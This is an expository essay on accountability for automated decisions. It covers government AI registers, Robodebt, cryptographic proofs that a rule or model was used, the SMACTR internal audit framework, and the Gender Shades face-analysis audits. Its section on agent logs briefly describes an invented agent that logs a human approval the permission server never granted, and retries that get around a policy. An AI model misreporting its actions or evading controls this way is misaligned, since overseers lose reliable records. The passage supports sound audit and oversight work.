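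Public registers of government algorithms have similar gaps. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the entries for all 409 systems in the Canadian government's first AI register. Nearly a quarter did not specify the data used, and few explained how agencies train staff to interpret the outputs or recognise mistakes. Das and colleagues conclude that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability". They studied only the published entries, so the agencies may hold better records internally, but an affected person would have to know to ask for them.

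Cobbe and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, calling for ways to verify the integrity and truth of records and for regulators to help define what reviewability requires in practice. Truth is harder to verify than integrity because it requires evidence from outside the record, such as an employer's payslips in the case of Robodebt.

### Records and power

A forum can have good records and still be unable to change anything. Cobbe and colleagues concede this, and add that records will not reveal an organisation's business model or settle who gains power from automation. They reply that records fill a gap by exposing the assumptions and priorities of the people in charge, which courts, regulators and others can then use. Robodebt supports this modest claim. The Ombudsman had contradictory legal opinions and powers to demand more, but used neither effectively.

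A Dutch case has the opposite problem. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola, a tool that a city's caseworkers use to assess eligibility for welfare. It applies welfare law as coded rules. The city's ombudsman can investigate, and the municipality must cooperate. But the city's impact assessment mentions "legal tests" before deployment without describing them, so the ombudsman could not use the existing documents to check how the software implements the law. The assessment also omits an error rate, on the ground that errors are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

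de Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and their accounts of how harm might arise are scenarios, which they built with help from eight participants. The missing description of the legal tests is still troubling after Robodebt, where the central question was whether a simple rule followed welfare law. The public register told residents even less. It recorded that the city had completed its assessments but not what they found.

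In England, obtaining the records may be the harder task. Sales explains that courts do not ordinarily order disclosure of documents in judicial review. They rely instead on a duty of candour, which requires the public body to explain all the relevant facts. He expects design documents and training manuals to become more important as evidence, though claimants have little time to find and understand them. *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025) counts at least 55 automated systems that the UK government has used, many of them poorly understood, and proposes adding algorithmic audits to the duty of candour. The audits would give judges evidence beyond the department's own description of its system.

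### Logs for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as email or a database, so the record of its use is longer. The agent also often writes the log of its own actions, which creates a new difficulty. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. An auditor tests this claim for one month's emails with attachments by comparing the logs of the agent, the server that grants permissions, and the mail gateway that delivers messages. For one email, all three logs agree. For another, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the permission server's log has no matching approval. That email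 disproves the claim, provided the server's log is complete. The auditor cannot determine whether a third email was approved because the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage.

Firms often offer cryptographically signed logs as proof of good conduct. A signature can show that someone altered an entry, but not that the agent failed to log an action. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that an auditor cannot confirm a claim about all of an agent's actions without a separate record of every action. In the example, the mail gateway provides that record. Even complete logs would not show whether the person who approved an email understood it.

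Draft standards do not yet require every detail a reviewer needs. One Internet Engineering Task Force draft, current in September 2026, sets a minimum of seven fields for an agent's audit record. According to Zhao, these include the action requested but not particulars such as the recipient, so a log could meet the minimum without showing where an email went. *Auditable Agents* (2026), the earlier framework on which Zhao builds, also calls for recording the context of each action. Without that context, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary success from a retry that got around a policy.

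The problem of many hands also arises when agents delegate work to one another. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe each handover as a potential gap in accountability. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every action and handover, and giving each running copy of an agent a lasting identifier so that investigators can tell identical copies apart. It also advises organisations to assign responsibility to named roles in advance, because they may never find a single decisive actor afterwards.

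*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the logging work. Developers build the logging system, deployers configure and protect it, and whoever runs the layer that coordinates several agents keeps their records consistent. It recommends that the logs include the agent's reasoning and the plans it rejected, which would help an investigator but add to the privacy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may hold the full task, intermediate reasoning and personal data that the agent retrieved, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

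## Accountable algorithms: proving that a rule was followed without publishing it

Reviewers can use records only if they can see them, and organisations often have reasons, some of them good, to keep them secret. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed using cryptography to get around this. An organisation would publish evidence that it had applied one fixed rule to everyone, while keeping the rule and people's data secret. A court could still order the organisation to reveal both later.

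### Procedural regularity

Kroll and colleagues call their goal procedural regularity, which means that an organisation decides under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently in each case. The organisation does not have to disclose the rules in full, but it must commit itself to them in advance. The idea comes from due process in American constitutional law, which requires rules to be general and not aimed at particular people. It has four parts:

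- The organisation used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- A reviewer who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any random input.

The second part guards against a rule tailored to a target. A corrupt tax authority that wanted to audit a critic could guess what his tax return would contain, then write a selection rule that would pick him. It could not do this if it had to commit to the rule well before he filed.

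Publishing the code would be simpler, but tax cheats could use a published audit rule to avoid detection, and lenders want to protect their scoring formulas. An applicant who read the published rule could also still wonder whether the agency had used it in her case. Black-box testing does not remove that doubt, since testers learn little about inputs they haven't tried.

### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment is the digital equivalent of a document in a sealed envelope. In a common method, the agency takes a file *m*, such as the code for its rule, and adds a long random number *r*. It runs both through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters:

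*c* = *H*(*m*, *r*)

The agency publishes *c* and keeps *m* and *r* secret. If a court later demands the rule, the agency hands over both, and the court repeats the calculation to see whether it gets *c*.

A commitment needs two properties, hiding and binding. Hiding means that nobody can work out the file from *c*. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the file's likely contents, such as "application refused", and check whether the hash matched. Binding means that nobody can feasibly find a different file and number that produce the same *c*. An agency that published *c* in March therefore cannot show a court a milder rule in October and pass it off as the original.

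Even with a commitment, an agency could seal a meaningless file or refuse to open the real one. The court would then know that the agency had misbehaved, but not how. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing file.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind man that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the colours differ, but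 he still does not know which ball is which colour.

Proofs about software also rely on random checks, though far more elaborate ones. The agency makes three commitments for each decision: *A* to the rule, *B* to the person's data and *C* to the outcome. It then proves that applying the rule in *A* to the data in *B* gives the outcome in *C*. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the contents of the commitments. If *A* is the same in every case, the agency used one rule for everyone.

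The agency can also prove facts about the rule itself. For example, a lender could prove that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if the lender had entered her gender as male.

### Verifiable randomness

Random choices are hard to check because a rigged draw can produce any result that a fair one can. An official could rerun a lottery program until a friend won, then present the last run as the only one. An employee of the American Multi-State Lottery Association rigged real draws by installing software on the computer that drew the numbers, and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

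Kroll and colleagues propose that the software take all its randomness from one recorded number, called a seed. The same seed always gives the same results, so a reviewer can replay the draw. Whoever chooses the seed could rig the draw, so they recommend mixing numbers from several sources, including a value the agency commits to early and one from a public ceremony or a trusted outsider. The agency must commit first, because otherwise it could wait to see the other numbers and choose its own to favour a particular applicant.

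### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues applied these tools to the US diversity visa lottery, through which the State Department granted 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year to people from underrepresented countries. The department grouped applicants by region, put each group in random order and took a set number from the top of each list. It then screened the winners for eligibility.

Some applicants suspected that the government favoured its friends. This suspicion could endanger winners if people at home took a visa as a sign of secret collaboration. The first results reported for the 2012 lottery were also wrong, because of programming errors and lax management.

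Publishing the code would not have settled these suspicions. The program took random numbers from the operating system, so running it again would have produced different winners. Publishing the list of applicants would have exposed people who wanted to keep their applications private. Replacing names with record numbers would not have helped, because officials could have assigned the winning numbers to their favourites afterwards.

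The redesigned lottery would work as follows:

1. Well before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its source code in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Before applications open, it also publishes the random value it will contribute to the seed.
2. It collects the applications and publishes a commitment to all the data in them.
3. A public ceremony, or a group of independent organisations, supplies further random numbers. The department combines them with its own value and data from the applications to make the seed.
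4. The software orders the applicants, applies the regional limits and produces the winners.
5. The department announces the results with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed code, run on the committed data, produced them.

Each applicant can check, without seeing the code or anyone else's application, that the department fixed its code in advance, used that code in the draw, and did not control the seed. If the department gave her the key to a separate commitment for her own entry, she could also confirm that it had recorded her details correctly.

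A court or auditor can demand the code, the applications and the random choices, match them to the commitments and rerun the draw. Unlike the applicant, it can also check whether the code follows the statute that sets the lottery's rules.

Officials could still add fake applications and, if one of them won, give the visa to anyone they liked. The proof would be valid anyway, because it covers whatever applications the department committed to. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that preventing this is technically difficult, and point to methods from secure electronic voting.

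### The swap problem

An organisation can pass an audit with one system and then use another, even without bad intent. In many American jurisdictions, officials had to certify voting software before an election, but polling places sometimes ran newer, uncertified versions because of pressure to add features or fix bugs.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains how a commitment addresses the problem, using the example of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. The insurer commits to the model, and the auditor tests it without seeing inside. The insurer publishes the commitment, which the auditor may sign. Each customer then receives a decision with a proof that the committed model produced it. If the insurer switched models, it could not produce a valid proof. But a certificate covers only the data used in the audit, so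 the auditor needs test data that the insurer had not seen when it committed.

Proving every decision can take a lot of computation. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) lets users challenge a provider to show that its answers come from the evaluated model. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) certifies a model's fairness and then guarantees that the provider uses that model for the vast majority of customers' queries. This guarantee is weaker than a proof for every answer, and it may not help a customer whose query falls outside that majority.

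In the loan case, the commitment, like an audit, would have to cover the manager's cut-off as well as the scoring model.

### Proofs for large models

Kroll and colleagues warned in 2017 that their methods could be inefficient for some applications. Machine learning was difficult because a proof has to account for every intermediate value in a calculation that may involve billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) adds that proofs use a kind of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips are not designed for. In an earlier system it reviews, proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took close to 15 minutes.

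Researchers have since made proofs much faster. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) proved that a model with 47 million parameters met a fairness measure, without revealing the model. It saved time by calculating fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about its inputs, instead of proving each answer separately. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a language model performs on text that an auditor chooses. Committing to the largest model tested takes roughly half an hour, and each test then takes about two minutes.

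Two systems from November 2026 prove that a particular language model produced a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic researchers built with academic and industry collaborators. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a prover for models with about 32 billion parameters.

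| System | What it proves | Largest model tested | Reported proving speed | Hides the model? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairZK | The model meets a fairness measure | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | Yes | Zhang and Dong |
| zkLLMPoT | The model reaches a claimed score on the auditor's text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, covering the main operations | Yes | *zkLLMPoT* |
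| FlashProve | The model produced a reply | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active for each token | About 110 tokens a second | Yes | Pogorelec |
| Sable | The model produced a whole reply | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | Solberg |

The speeds are not directly comparable because the systems prove different things on different hardware. According to Solberg, for instance, a FlashProve proof by default checks only the one token that follows a 1,024-token stretch of text.

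Producing a proof still takes far more computing than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it, and proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. For FlashProve, Pogorelec reports an overhead of about 72 times per processor, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof is much faster, taking about 17 seconds for FlashProve and 19 for Sable. With this much overhead, an auditor could reasonably demand proofs for a sample of a chatbot's replies, but few companies would want to prove them all.

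Sable is faster than earlier provers partly because it does not hide the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's parameters, so he intends Sable for models whose parameters are already public. Sable also requires the provider to run a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary versions can give slightly different results on different hardware. On one test text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. An auditor would therefore need to test the version that customers use.

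Some ways to check which model is running take less computation. Xia and colleagues list secure hardware, which is fast but requires trust in the chip maker, and statistical fingerprints of a model's internal activity, which give weaker guarantees. These may be good enough for many audits.

### Valid proofs of unlawful decisions

Robodebt could have satisfied all four parts of procedural regularity, and its debts would still have been unlawful. The Department of Human Services could have committed to income averaging in 2015, applied it to everyone and issued a valid proof with each debt. The proofs would not have exposed the false fortnightly incomes, because a commitment fixes the data without showing that they are true.

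Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy, and that verified software may follow a specification that is itself unlawful. They think similar tools could help with discrimination, but a proof needs a precise definition of fairness, and they do not expect lawmakers or computer scientists to supply one that everyone accepts.

Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, objected that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code. This is a strong objection to relying on proofs alone, but it matters less if the proofs are meant to give a court reliable evidence, as Kroll and colleagues mainly intend.

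### Designing for later oversight

Kroll and colleagues advise computer scientists to stop waiting for a complete specification. Legislators leave laws vague because they cannot agree on details, cannot foresee every case or want to see what works, and courts settle the meaning later, one dispute at a time. Programmers should therefore build systems that meet today's specification and that a court can review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues think investigations of fairness should always remain open to such review.

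They also advise lawmakers not to leave policy choices to programmers, who may lack policy expertise and whom voters can't easily hold to account. A law could instead list the properties the software must have and require developers to make them provable. Developers have to do this when they design the software, because an agency that never recorded its seed or committed to its rule cannot produce the evidence afterwards.

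Courts would also have to decide whether to trust the proofs. Kroll and colleagues compare this with DNA evidence, which American courts took years to accept. FlashProve illustrates the difficulty. Its developers proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. But according to Pogorelec, they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

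## Internal audit before launch: the SMACTR framework

Kroll and colleagues' proofs can show that an organisation followed its rule, but someone still has to ask whether it should use that rule, preferably before launch. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed that companies give this job to an audit team of their own employees. Most of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. Their procedure, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

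The gap in the title affects both outside auditors and builders. Outside auditors usually arrive after launch, when a system may already have hurt people. They often have only black-box access, because companies protect training data and intermediate versions of a model as trade secrets. Builders have full access, but they find it hard to foresee harm before launch and may be unable to trace a problem to its source afterwards.

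Ordinary quality checks do not close this gap. Raji and colleagues compare an AI system with a power plant that runs reliably while polluting its surroundings. An audit for social harm therefore needs its own standard. The industry had not agreed on one, so they chose each company's own declared AI principles. They acknowledge the criticism that such principles are vague and do not make anyone accountable. The choice also rewards companies for promising little, because their audits will be easy to pass.

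### Methods from aerospace, medicine and finance

Aerospace supplied three of the framework's tools, including design checklists and traceability. Designers use checklists to check that they have considered known hazards, though people may tick the boxes without thinking if a checklist is badly written. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions, so an auditor would ask engineers how they looked for bias rather than whether they did. Traceability means being able to follow each requirement from its source to the part of the design that meets it. This is harder in machine learning, where the origins of a large dataset may be unclear and nobody can match a model's parameters to particular requirements.

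The third tool, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), is a methodical search for the ways a design could fail. A team lists each possible failure with its causes and effects, then ranks the failures to decide what to fix first. In a common version, engineers score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. A photo booth that ignores some customers' smiles might score 5 × 6 × 8 = 240, where difficulty of detection gets an 8 because those customers probably leave without complaining. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA for ethical risks in AI products. The chart they propose ranks such risks only by severity and likelihood. Omitting difficulty of detection is a loss, because harm to a small group can easily go unnoticed.

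US law requires makers of medical devices to follow "design controls", documented procedures for showing that a device suits its intended use. The intended use determines how strict the controls are, so a brain implant needs many more than a tongue depressor. By the same reasoning, an image classifier needs stricter controls in a product that identifies tumours than in one that identifies cats. Manufacturers keep the evidence in a design history file, which records the design, its reviews, its tests and every change. They also keep a risk assessment, which they update as they discover new hazards.

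The auditor's right to see information, people and records across the whole company comes from finance. When companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, financial auditors at first kept to manual checks and worked "around the computer", much as outside testers of AI systems do now. A corporate scandal and new legislation in the 1970s increased the need to examine the accounting systems directly.

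AI developers work in quick cycles and write less down than aircraft makers, so these methods do not transfer easily. Raji and colleagues accept that their audits will slow teams down and describe the process as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

### The five stages and their documents

| Stage | Auditors produce | Product and engineering teams supply | Both produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | Statement of principles; product requirements document | |
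| Mapping | Map of the people involved; notes from interviews; review of the design history | Existing descriptions of the system and how the team built it | First version of the FMEA |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of required documents | Datasheets; model cards; design documents | |
| Testing | Results of adversarial tests; ethical risk chart | Access to the system | |
| Reflection | Final risk analysis; summary report | Design records for the history file | Plan for fixing or reducing the risks |

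During scoping, auditors establish what the product is for and look at similar products elsewhere, but barely examine the system itself. Since developers may not notice their own assumptions, the ethical review should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups. One suggested exercise is to ask reviewers for a first opinion, then ask whether they might come to regret it.

In the **mapping** stage, auditors record who worked on each part of the system, so that investigators have somewhere to start when many people contributed to a harm. They interview people close to development, because decisions that made sense separately can cause problems together. They also look for value judgements implicit in the team's choice of metrics.

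**Artifact collection.** The auditors gather the development records and check what is missing. They can require the team to write the missing documents, or the auditors can write them. Documents written this late deserve some suspicion, as do reasons that officials give late in judicial review.

A datasheet describes a dataset, as an electronics manufacturer's datasheet describes a component. It records who or what the data covers, how the collectors obtained it, and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, the assumptions behind it, the data used to evaluate it, and how well it performs for different groups of people. Timnit Gebru led the work on datasheets and Margaret Mitchell led the work on model cards. Both also co-wrote the paper that introduced SMACTR.

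**Testing.** Auditors start with the most serious failures in the FMEA and try to provoke them with tailored inputs. They then rate each risk by combining its severity with how often the failure occurred in testing.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage, and the two teams agree on repairs. An algorithmic design history file collects all the documents so a later reader can reconstruct the main decisions. The auditors draw on this file for their summary report.

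Raji and colleagues do not specify how good a result has to be. If a classifier works less well for one group, the engineers will want to know how small the difference must be before they can launch. Safety engineers usually have a threshold for tolerable risk. Raji and colleagues hope that ethics will acquire something similar, but until then the company under audit decides what is good enough.

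### A photo booth that waits for a smile

The paper works through two invented projects at Company X, a software consultancy whose five principles are transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. In the first, a firm called Happy-Go-Lucky wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles.

At the scoping stage, the worst likely outcome of the smile-triggered photo booth seems to be a dissatisfied customer. Mapping shows that the booth may also fail people with autism, people from cultures where smiling is less common in formal photographs, and anyone who wants a serious picture. Because the booth requires a smile, its design would exclude all of them.

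The auditors then read the documents. The engineers trained the detector on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Its datasheet shows a fair balance of men and women (58.1% are labelled female), but 77.8% are 45 or younger. The model card warns against treating a smile as proof that someone is happy. In testing, the auditors try images chosen to confuse the detector and find that it works less well for some underrepresented groups. They also note that the privacy principle applies because pictures of faces are biometric data.

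The risk chart might look like this. The failures and most of the remedies follow the paper, and the ratings are illustrative.

| Possible failure | Principle | Severity | Likelihood | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera ignores people who smile differently or not at all | Fairness | Mid | High | Turn the smile trigger off by default and let customers opt in |
| The camera misses older customers' smiles | Fairness | Mid | Mid | Add older faces to the training data, retrain and test again by age |
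| The booth stores face images without proper consent | Privacy | High | Mid | Ask permission on screen and store the images safely |
| A client reuses the model to judge people's moods | Safety | High | Low | Describe a smile in the model card as a pose, not an emotion |

Once the teams have made these changes, Company X could approve the product. The first change is probably the most useful, and it does not alter the model. Better training data would help the detector recognise more smiles, but it would not help a customer who does not want to smile.

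### A tool that perhaps nobody should build

Company X's second client wants software to screen reports of child abuse, similar to tools that real child welfare agencies have used. Deaths and broken families are already foreseeable risks at the scoping stage. A false alarm takes up caseworkers' time and may separate a child from a family that could have recovered, while a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. As with the loan model, someone has to weigh the two kinds of error against each other.

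The auditors would run the model on family profiles, altering details that correlate with race or income to see whether the risk score changes. They would also have to consider the privacy of children's records. The final stage produces a list of repairs for the booth, but Raji and colleagues think the company might suspend or cancel the screening tool, partly because its team may be unable to make the repairs it needs.

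The framework's most important claim is that an internal audit can end with a decision not to build, but this is also the hardest claim to test with invented examples. Company X would lose a client by cancelling, and the auditors who recommended it would be its own employees. Raji and colleagues describe how the audit informs the people who decide on deployment, but do not give the auditors a veto.

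### Auditors on the payroll

Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the target of the audit. They warn that companies can end up using audits to manage their reputations, and they treat internal audit as one part of a larger system of checks. In Bovens's terms, an audit team can question its colleagues and judge their answers, but it usually depends on management to impose any consequences. The audit documents can still help outsiders if the company releases them.

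Raji and colleagues suggest that if internal auditors follow a fixed, published method, the people they audit will find it harder to dismiss the findings as personal opinion. They cite surveys of tax compliance in which companies were readier to accept audits that followed an established method. But an employee who criticises a product lacks a tax authority's power to enforce its findings.

Critics of internal scrutiny often cite what happened to two of the paper's authors, Gebru and Mitchell, who jointly led Google's team on ethical AI. In late 2020, managers asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions for staying and offered to agree a leaving date if they were not met. Google treated this as a resignation and ended her employment at once, while Gebru said the company had fired her. Jeff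 Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper had reached internal reviewers too late and ignored relevant research.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

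The case is limited evidence about SMACTR, because neither woman was auditing a product and the first dispute concerned publication. If Google's account of Mitchell's conduct is right, many employers would have dismissed her. But Google employed both critics, reviewed the paper, investigated the conduct and decided the outcome, with no independent internal body to judge between the company and its critics. An auditor thinking of recommending that a product be cancelled would have reason to consider that.

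### Reporting to the board

The three lines model is an older answer to this problem from corporate governance. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies it to companies that build the most capable AI models.

- The **first line** makes and sells the product, and is responsible for managing its risks.
- The **second line** consists of specialists, for instance in risk or compliance, who help the first line and challenge it.
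- The **third line** is internal audit. It stays out of core operations, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs, and reports directly to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee.

Boards need this because most directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report, which may, for example, rest on a flawed method. Schuett adds that internal auditors could also receive complaints from whistleblowers, such as an engineer whose manager has threatened dismissal over a safety concern.

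"Internal audit" therefore has two meanings. Raji and colleagues mean an audit by a company's own employees, while Schuett means a permanent unit with a protected line to the board. SMACTR's auditors resemble the second line in some respects, since they help write the repair plan and present their findings to company leaders and product teams. That closeness makes repairs more likely, but auditors who helped design a remedy are poorly placed to judge later whether it worked. The two ideas are still compatible. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) suggests that the third line could run an audit like Raji and colleagues' or commission one from outside.

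Robodebt shows why it matters whom an internal audit unit reports to. A unit that answered to someone above the head of Human Services might have pursued the abandoned legal advice or PwC's undelivered report. A government department has no board of directors, however, so the unit would have to report to someone else.

Reporting to the board protects auditors from executives, but not from the company's interests, which the directors share. Schuett also warns that senior management can capture an internal audit unit, that audits slow work down, and that their value depends on whether individual auditors can spot bad practice. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But a board has less reason to want to hear about a biased product than about fraud, because fraud harms the company, while a biased product may harm only people outside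 it.

### Internal audit at AI companies

Based on public information, Schuett thought that leading AI developers did not seem to have an internal audit unit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for one in the published safety policies of twelve companies. Seven scored 0% for internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its policy mentions independent internal audit but does not make clear that the auditors examine AI risks. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, scored 25% for promising audits of compliance with its policy. Anthropic also scored 25%, for reviews that it did not assign to an internal audit unit.

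These scores measure written commitments, so a zero does not prove that a company has no internal auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe internal audit as standard at listed companies, a group that includes Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Their auditors may not be responsible for AI safety. Adding that duty would be easier than creating an audit unit from nothing, as a young research company may have to do.

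The lines were also blurred where companies had relevant roles. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions to train or deploy models and oversaw compliance with the safety policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the job belonged to the first line or the second. OpenAI had a board committee on safety that could demand information from executives, and the board could reverse the executives' decisions. OpenAI therefore had a suitable body to receive internal auditors' reports, but its safety policy did not provide for internal auditors.

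Little had changed by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta set up ways to audit its safety policy. It remained unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Both companies' leaders have since signed the White House accord of September 2026. The accord calls for an internal team to check safety controls and an independent board committee to receive auditors' reports, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

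Companies that set up such a unit will have to choose between access and independence. Gomez and colleagues point out that employees can examine secret models with less risk of a leak, while an outside firm is more independent. They favour a mixture, in which a permanent in-house head of audit brings in outside specialists and decides how much each specialist may see.

They also propose that auditors look beyond the model, at the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and at the people who authorise its release. Tests of a model go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases arrive roughly every 110 days, so auditors who test only the current model may have to start again three times a year. Lines of authority change less often, so an audit of who can stop a launch might stay useful through several releases.

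## Audits of face analysis by outside researchers

Two years before Gebru helped write the SMACTR paper, she took part in an audit that no company had ordered or could keep private. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. All three made most of their mistakes on women with darker skin. Joy Buolamwini had begun the project in 2016 as a master's thesis at MIT, prompted by her own struggles with face-detection software, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a retrospective by the Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy group she founded.

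"Gender Shades" was an uncommissioned audit of three face analysis programs, done with black-box access. But its co-author Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, and Microsoft sold one of the programs.

### The parliamentarians

Developers of face-analysis software often reported a single accuracy figure, measured on a standard collection of photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the people in two such collections by skin type and found that 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other had lighter skin. A program could therefore score high accuracy on either collection while often failing on people with darker skin.

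They built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the portraits were public. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. They counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. They used only two gender labels because the programs did.

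In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the share of each group whose gender each program got wrong.

| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
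| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

For darker-skinned women, the error rates of IBM and Face++ were closer to the 50% expected from a coin toss than to their error rates for lighter-skinned men. Comparing results by skin type alone would have hidden much of this gap. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people overall, but almost none of the men and a third of the women.

Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked at South Africa separately. They did this because the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, which could have explained the pattern. The South African portraits were of good quality, and the members' skin types varied widely. Every mistake that Microsoft's program made on these portraits was on a darker-skinned woman.

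### The second test

Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed a procedure from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw warn the manufacturer before telling the public. They sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names left out. In February 2018 the *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same portraits, which they had not shared with any company. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The table shows the percentage-point gap in error rates between the groups each program classified worst and best.

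| Company | Named in the first study? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM within 66 days of the warning and the others within about 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, far more than for any other group, and their overall accuracy improved. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

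IBM had reported that the new version of its program had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a similar test of its own. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99% confidence, while the outside researchers counted them all. Neither calculation is wrong, but a customer who read only IBM's figure would have learned little about how the program performed on faces it classified with less confidence.

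This does not quite prove that publicity works. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well, and Raji and Buolamwini say they can draw no conclusion about those companies' rate of progress. Still, the audit probably played a substantial part in the improvements at the three companies it named. They improved quickly and made their largest gains where the audit had found the largest errors, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their updates.

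Bovens counted bad publicity among the informal consequences an actor can face, and conditions here were unusually good for it to work. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once made each of them reluctant to be the one that had not fixed the problem. The problem was also easy to measure, and the companies appear to have fixed it largely with more varied training data. Critics of Robodebt also had publicity, from late 2016, but welfare recipients could not move to a competing department, and the department kept averaging incomes for almost three more years.

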